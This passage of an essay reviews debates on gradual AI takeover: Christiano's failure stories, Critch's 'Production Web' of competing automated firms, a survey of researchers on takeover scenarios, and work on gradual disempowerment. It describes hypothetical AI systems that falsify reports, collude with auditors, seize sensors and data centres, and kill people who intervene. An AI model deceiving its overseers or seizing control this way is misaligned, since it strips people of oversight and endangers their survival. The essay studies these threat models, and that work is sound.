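He conceded more on timing. He called Part I "misleading" because it describes the last period in which people could still have prevented disaster, and to an onlooker that period might be very short. He wrote that if AI had built a vast structure around the sun by 2050, it isn't clear that anyone would care what had happened in 2048 and 2049. He expected a robot takeover soon after humans lost control, perhaps within about a year. He thought the most misleading part was the closing sentence of Part I, about humanity spreading through the stars.

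When Clarke later asked how bad the locked-in world would be, there were four candidates:

- Humans become far less powerful than AI systems and slowly go extinct, as some insects do in our world.
- AI cures disease and ageing, but people have no real freedom or understanding and spend their lives in addictive, unrewarding virtual worlds.
- Life is better than today, but human values are one force among many, and people can use only 1 per cent of the resources that humanity could have had across the universe.
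- Life is much better than today, because people corrected the proxies along the way until they captured much of what matters, though humanity still doesn't use all of those resources.

Clarke thought Christiano had something like the third in mind, but couldn't see why it was the most likely. That reading closely matches the sentence Christiano had already called misleading. In a comment on Clarke's post, Donald Hobson argued that even 1 per cent was too hopeful, because almost any simple goal, pursued hard enough, leads to a world unlike the present one, and humans would be very bad at defending their share against far more capable systems. Hobson conceded that this might take decades.

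One person who replied to Grue_Slinky usually imagined a more comfortable version, in which everyone alive leads a great life, with love, honour and justice intact, but humanity loses over 99 per cent of the future's potential value. The commenter had mentioned this to about six people interested in AI safety, and none shared the impression. They found Part I convincing, but pictured daily life in it as worse than it is now.

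The commenter's two claims can both be true. Suppose today's world is worth 1 unit and the best possible future is worth 10,000. People who kept 1 per cent of that future would have 100 units, which is 100 times what they have today but 99 per cent less than they could have had.

One reason to call this a catastrophe depends on something close to the total view in population ethics, which measures a future by adding up the value of all the lives in it. On that view, lives that never come to exist count as a loss, and the universe could hold an enormous number of them. Someone who cares only about how people's lives actually go might be quite content with the same world. Someone who values self-government might still call it a catastrophe because people had permanently lost control of their future.

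The size of the loss also depends on what AI systems would do with the rest of the universe. Much of the value might survive if they filled it with flourishing minds of their own, but filling it with suffering minds could be worse than leaving it empty. Eli Tyre, another commenter on *What failure looks like*, said this question was the one that really mattered in Part I. In the interview with Filan, Christiano estimated that failure to align AI makes the future 10 to 20 per cent worse in expectation, allowing for the chance that people succeed. If they failed as badly as possible, he thought the loss would be close to 100 per cent, though the outcome would probably not be quite as bad as a barren Earth.

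### What AI risk researchers thought

In August 2020, the month before Clarke's post appeared, Clarke and two colleagues asked 135 prominent researchers in AI safety and governance which disasters they found most plausible, and 75 of them (56 per cent) replied. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, reported the results the following June. Respondents had to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and then give the probability of each of these scenarios:

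- A single hostile system quickly takes over the world, as in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.
- In the Part II story, several influence-seeking systems cause human extinction or a permanent loss of all influence.
- In the Part I story, humans permanently lose some influence, without either of the outcomes above.
- AI makes a war between humans worse, and the war causes the catastrophe.
- Someone deliberately misuses AI.
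- Something else happens.

Respondents gave each of Christiano's stories, the sudden takeover, war and misuse a median of between 10 and 12.5 per cent and a mean of between 15 and 18 per cent. They gave "something else" the highest figures, with a median of 20 per cent and a mean of 25. The median respondent gave a combined 50 per cent to the three scenarios in which misaligned AI takes control.

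Respondents disagreed a lot, even though the medians were similar. For every scenario, at least one person gave a probability of 70 per cent or more, yet 64 per cent of respondents gave at least three scenarios 10 per cent or less. Respondents also had little confidence in their answers, with a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 (answers picked at random) to 6 (the certainty one has about a fair die).

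These figures don't measure how likely either story is. A researcher who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 per cent and gives Part I 12.5 per cent of that thinks there is a 1.25 per cent chance of a Part I catastrophe. The survey also sampled only people who had chosen to work on AI risk. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* compares it with earlier surveys, which asked a broader group of AI experts how likely a catastrophe was. In 2025, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* still noted a lack of data on which scenarios experts find most plausible.

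The survey's wording also causes a problem for Part I, which it limited to cases in which humans lose some influence and neither of the other takeover stories occurs. A respondent who shared Christiano's later view that Part I becomes catastrophic through power-seeking would have had trouble classifying it. In replies on the LessWrong copy of *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, the survey's organisers acknowledged that the scenarios were not clearly separate and advised readers to take the results "with a grain of salt".

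## Critch's version: failure through competition among many AI systems

Competition could make the loss of control permanent even if no AI system set out to seize power. In March 2021, Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, posted *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, which tells several stories in which humanity dies out because of AI, although no single person, company or machine is the cause. "Multipolar" describes a world in which many AI systems or their owners hold power and none dominates. Critch thought people could solve these problems, but he didn't try to show how, because he didn't think anyone should need a solution before admitting that a problem exists.

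### The Production Web

Critch's main story begins when researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning, and competing technology firms use it to build management assistants. These assistants study a company's cash flow, work and messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers soon find that they can let the software direct their staff. Companies that don't automate fall behind, so the software spreads through nearly every industry and replaces managers, sometimes including the chief executive.

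The most automated companies make deals fastest and begin to trade mainly with one another. Firms in materials, property, construction and utilities join with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. Together they form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it. One firm extends the software to engineering, including upgrading the management assistant itself. Within a few years, machines replace nearly all the web's human workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

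To most people this looks like a boom, because goods are plentiful and very cheap. But the companies find human-run banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, which leaves regulators without a paper trail. Board members can't tell whether their own companies are serving people or merely keeping them happy. The courts can't help much either, because competition cases depend on harm to consumers, who are getting cheap goods.

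Eventually everyone agrees that the companies' goals conflict with human survival. By then their facilities are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies no longer have to please anyone, and they gradually use up or destroy the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need and machines don't.

Critch retells the story twice with the same ending, once with engineers losing their jobs before managers and once with banks that automate to keep up. In the second version, governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies and boom, so stricter countries relax their rules or lose importance.

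He also describes faster versions. In one, automated organisations that trade in a digital currency take over the economy within about two years, winning people over with free houses. In another, two countries deter each other with automatic retaliation, and a false alarm starts a war that kills everyone. The outcome is the same if human officers watch the screens but have orders to retaliate.

### Why one scrupulous company makes no difference

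Critch calls the competitive pressure in these stories a robust agent-agnostic process (RAAP), meaning a process that tends to reach the same result whichever agents carry out its steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. Different people can lead, and if one person wanders off, the others keep walking and that person catches up.

Suppose that the owners of one company in the web bring in managers who insist that people make every major decision. The company now takes days over deals that its rivals close in seconds. Its customers leave, and it either automates after all or shrinks until its policy no longer affects anyone else. The web carries on, which is what "robust" means here. Critch sees the same process in the race between AI developers, where a company that keeps its safety standards falls behind. But he also cites research showing that competition has sometimes pushed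 industries towards higher standards, so the result depends on how an industry competes.

Critch concluded that aligning or shutting down one AI system or company might not be enough, and might even be harder than changing the conditions under which they all compete. He wanted developers to build AI systems with strong preferences against human extinction, and he wanted society to reduce competitive pressure and find ways for companies and countries to cooperate more. He considered both valuable and arguably necessary, but thought technical safety researchers were neglecting the second.

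Critch therefore called for more safety work on multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several AI systems learn by interacting, and on mechanism design, which studies how rules shape what agents do. In the comments he said a new researcher worried about extinction would do more good in these areas than on intent alignment, though he wasn't asking Christiano or other alignment researchers to change jobs. He argued that technology companies already have commercial reasons to make their systems do what the companies want, but nobody has a similar incentive to solve the bargaining problems between companies.

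### Would intent alignment be enough?

Christiano thought the story left out the most important step. He argued that an aligned firm would also automate fully, join the same trade network and produce at close to maximum efficiency. Competition explains why it would produce so much, but not what it would do with the proceeds. He asked where such a firm would use its resources against its shareholders' interests. Shareholders need water and air, so an aligned AI should work as hard to secure those as to power its factories. If the company were heading for disaster, an aligned chief executive would tell the board.

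Critch answered with a story about the board itself. At first the automated chief executive meets the directors regularly to check that it is doing what they want. The meetings slow the company down, so the directors tell it to act without meeting them first. It may warn them that its decisions will match their wishes less closely, but they tell it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but the boards fail to reach an agreement, which competition law may hinder.

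He also objected to treating alignment as all or nothing. On this view, small departures from what people want could add up to a disaster even if each looked acceptable, just as 1 reduced by 0.01 per cent a million times ends up close to zero.

Christiano replied that the automated chief executive was misaligned. He argued that an AI that behaves well only when someone can check its actions, and knows that its other actions will lead to that person's death, is a central example of what alignment research is supposed to prevent.

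They also disagreed about how much a competitor loses by caring about people. Christiano imagined an economy in which the average participant saves 99 per cent of income and he saves only 95 per cent, spending the rest on human needs. He estimated that his share would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If wealth grows in proportion to the savings rate, the loss is smaller. His wealth would grow by a factor of 10,000^(0.95/0.99), or about 6,900, so he would keep 69 per cent of his original share. On these numbers, competition would take an extremely long time to drive out people who spend a little on themselves.

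Critch agreed that supporting humans would take very few resources in the long run, but thought small advantages could matter a great deal early on. He imagined two rival cultures that both want to preserve human values. A group that puts efficiency first emerges within one of them. Its companies automate faster and give its country an advantage, so the rival country lets a similar group grow. The AI systems do what these groups want, but the groups don't care enough about human survival, and eventually the groups lose control too.

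Christiano asked why people who only want power would outcompete people who value human flourishing but invest just as heavily. Critch said the second group would often copy or invest in the first, because that would be the easiest way to gain influence. He also expected the production-minded parts of rival cultures to cooperate better with each other than the cultures as a whole did. Christiano couldn't see why, since an American widget maker that freely shared its methods with Chinese rivals would do worse than one that charged for them. Critch suggested that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both gained, but this is ordinary bargaining, which companies that care about people could do too.

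Critch and Christiano both expected competition to push badly aligned AI into use. They disagreed about whether competition could still destroy humanity if every AI system were intent-aligned. Christiano thought intent alignment would be enough to prevent the Production Web scenario, though not every AI catastrophe. Critch thought each system could satisfy its own operators well enough to stay in use while the systems together destroyed all the operators.

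The Production Web can't settle this, because its companies pursue whatever goals their early training happened to produce, and Critch accepted that Christiano would call them misaligned. The story of the two cultures is a better test because the AI in it does what its users want. But the story works only if the leaders of both countries fail to act until it is too late.

Carl Shulman thought governments would act. He noted that a few large powers controlled much of the world economy and even more of the AI and computing industries. If their AI advisers were honest, they would warn leaders that unregulated competition was going to kill everyone, including the leaders. Governments regulate companies and invade small countries over much smaller threats, and large powers have avoided nuclear war with one another. Shulman thought the United States and China might still wreck the world by knowingly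 taking huge risks, but that they probably wouldn't.

Another commenter answered with a version of the automated war in which military AI systems sincerely recommend hair-trigger threats, and leaders accept because they overestimate the systems' judgement. Shulman replied that AI good enough to run a war should also be able to forecast that danger. That seems right for AI that is equally good at everything, but leaders might trust a system with war because it had done well at other tasks. Critch put the chance of extinction through a race to give up control at 10 per cent or more this century, compared with about 3 per cent at most for a takeover by a single system.

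Rohin Shah thought such stories were plausible because of failures in both coordination and intent alignment, and that they would no longer seem very likely if people became much better at either. He guessed that technical researchers would do somewhat more good by working on intent alignment, but thought each person's interest in the topic mattered more. Critch strongly agreed about the importance of interest. Shah's view fits the board example well. The directors stop checking because of competition, and the lack of checks is deadly because the AI doesn't reliably do what they want when nobody is looking.

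### Christiano's more concrete story

*Another (outer) alignment failure story* (Christiano, 2021) describes a similar world. Christiano published it on 7 April, a week after Critch's post, which had reminded him of a draft. "Outer" refers to the assumption that the AI systems learn the goals they were trained on, and that the fault lies in those goals. Christiano wrote that he expected alignment to be easier, society to be less competent and the ending to be better than in the story.

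In the story, machine learning systems run factories, choose investments and design weapons. People soon can't follow the details, so they judge the systems by results. The systems' early mistakes are obvious. An automated financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme, and the system running a factory colludes with auditors to report income that doesn't exist. In a war game, defensive drones let the enemy take a city as long as messages from the city are reassuring.

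People respond sensibly by penalising systems for fraud discovered later, auditing the auditors and installing more sensors. When criminals use drones to rob and kidnap people, governments introduce rules that make attacks traceable, and the rules work. Countries also sign treaties that prevent some of the worst abuses. But other AI systems build and run most of these protections, and after a while nobody understands how the protections work. People train watchdog systems to look for danger, but those systems can always produce frightening stories, and people can no longer tell which are true.

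In this scenario, the AI systems have learned to make sure that nothing ever looks wrong. At first the easiest way to do that is to prevent trouble, but eventually it is easier to control the reports. The systems break into sensors, seize data centres and replace the training data with "images of optimal news forever". They stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene.

Part I of "What failure looks like" describes a gradual loss of human influence and leaves the ending vague. In Christiano's later story, the systems have a specific aim, society repairs many of the early failures, and humans end up dead or powerless. The machines attack the sensors because their training rewarded good reports. The Production Web also ends in disaster, but its companies destroy what people need while pursuing production. Christiano told Critch that every machine in the later story was misaligned, and that none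 was trying to help people and failing because of the others.

Competition still matters, because neither the United States nor China will slow down alone. But the treaties and safety rules show that a fair amount of cooperation might not save people who can't tell whether their protections work. A commenter asked why an inspection system wouldn't earn a reward by exposing the plot. Christiano replied that the plot would have to involve things people couldn't understand even when someone pointed them out. He considered this one way the story was more pessimistic than he usually is, since people might have time to use AI to solve alignment first.

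### How the stories compare

*Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios* (Clarke and Martin, 2021) sorts these stories by speed, by how many AI systems take over, and by what goes wrong with the systems' goals. In this table, "sudden" means that AI abilities jump within a short period.

| Story | Speed | Systems | Cause of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part I | Gradual | Many | They pursue flawed measures of what people want |
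| Christiano's April 2021 story | Gradual | Many | They make things look good to human judges |
| Production Web | Gradual | Many | They maximise production |
| Part II | Gradual | Many | They learn unrelated goals and seek influence |
| Fast Production Web | Sudden | Several | They maximise production and trade |
| Classic takeover | Sudden | One | It has a badly chosen or unrelated goal |

The last column follows Christiano's diagnosis in listing what each system is trying to do as the cause. For the Production Web, Critch would list competition instead. Clarke and Martin treat competition as a separate factor that can cause or worsen a catastrophe, and explain why some stories need more of it than others.

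In the Part I story, the systems' targets cover so much of what people care about that killing everyone would show up in the figures. Clarke and Martin put the chance that the systems leave some people alone at perhaps 50 per cent. Systems that pursue only production have no reason to avoid visible harm, so they would probably cause more and worse accidents early on, and companies would keep using them only if competition were especially strong. This makes the Production Web harder to believe as a story about crude production goals, and suggests that Critch's argument would be stronger if the companies seemed to serve people well until late in the story.

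### From companies to whole societies

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend the argument beyond companies to governments and culture. They cite both Christiano's essay and a later version of the Production Web as earlier work. Their central claim is that institutions serve people partly because they need people, and that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions won't replace that need.

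In the United States, wages have made up around 60 per cent of the economy for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. Companies produce what people want because people earn money and spend it. Governments also need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army. If AI does this work instead, voters and consumers may keep their formal rights but lose much of the power behind them. States funded by oil are a partial precedent, since they depend less on their citizens and are under less pressure to listen to them.

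A government could tax AI companies and share out the money, but it would no longer depend on the people it supported. Companies could also use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which would make the next round of automation harder to resist. This helps answer Mauricio's objection that collective action problems need not get worse over time, because each step here leaves people less able to prevent the next one.

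The argument also exposes a gap in Christiano's question about shareholders, because an AI system could serve a company's owners faithfully and still leave everyone else with no way to earn a living or bargain. That would be terrible for most people, but humanity would lose control to AI only if the owners lost power too. To explain how they might, Kulveit and colleagues point to pressure on decision-makers to delegate, and to England's landed aristocracy, which began the Industrial Revolution rich and still lost power to entrepreneurs. The example shows that property may not protect its owners, but it doesn't show that machines would replace them, since the aristocrats lost power to other people.

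Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that such accounts give technology too much power over society. Jedlička says that *Gradual Disempowerment* includes feedback that makes the danger worse but none that holds it back, and that in its account people slide towards disaster without serious opposition. Jedlička expects people to react to what they believe AI will do before it happens, just as customers who fear that a bank will fail can cause the failure by withdrawing their money. Political movements could form, countries could take different paths, and some trends could reverse.

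One reader had already made a similar complaint about the Production Web, arguing that it assumes companies always adopt the most efficient option, although large firms can stay inefficient for years and customers can revolt. Jedlička's point weakens any claim that gradual disempowerment is the natural result of present trends. But Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, arguing that one institution's attempt to restrain another can backfire and that AI surveillance could make protest ineffective. Jedlička gives good reasons to expect a fight over AI, but we can't infer from them who would win.

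Experiments can test a smaller part of Critch's argument by checking whether the way AI agents are organised changes the result. For example, researchers could simulate users who share a limited resource, and compare giving each user a separate agent with having one agent serve everyone. If the groups with separate agents did worse, that would support Critch's view that researchers can't judge a group of AI systems only by examining its members one at a time.

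Even that result wouldn't show that competition would defeat intent alignment. To test that, researchers would need agents that reliably try to do what their users want, warn them when competition is likely to cause harm, and can negotiate agreements that others keep. They would also need to let users change the rules after seeing the damage. Giving everyone the same agent avoids competition between agents, but in the real world it would also make everyone depend on a single system, and takeover by a single system is a danger Christiano and Critch had both set aside.
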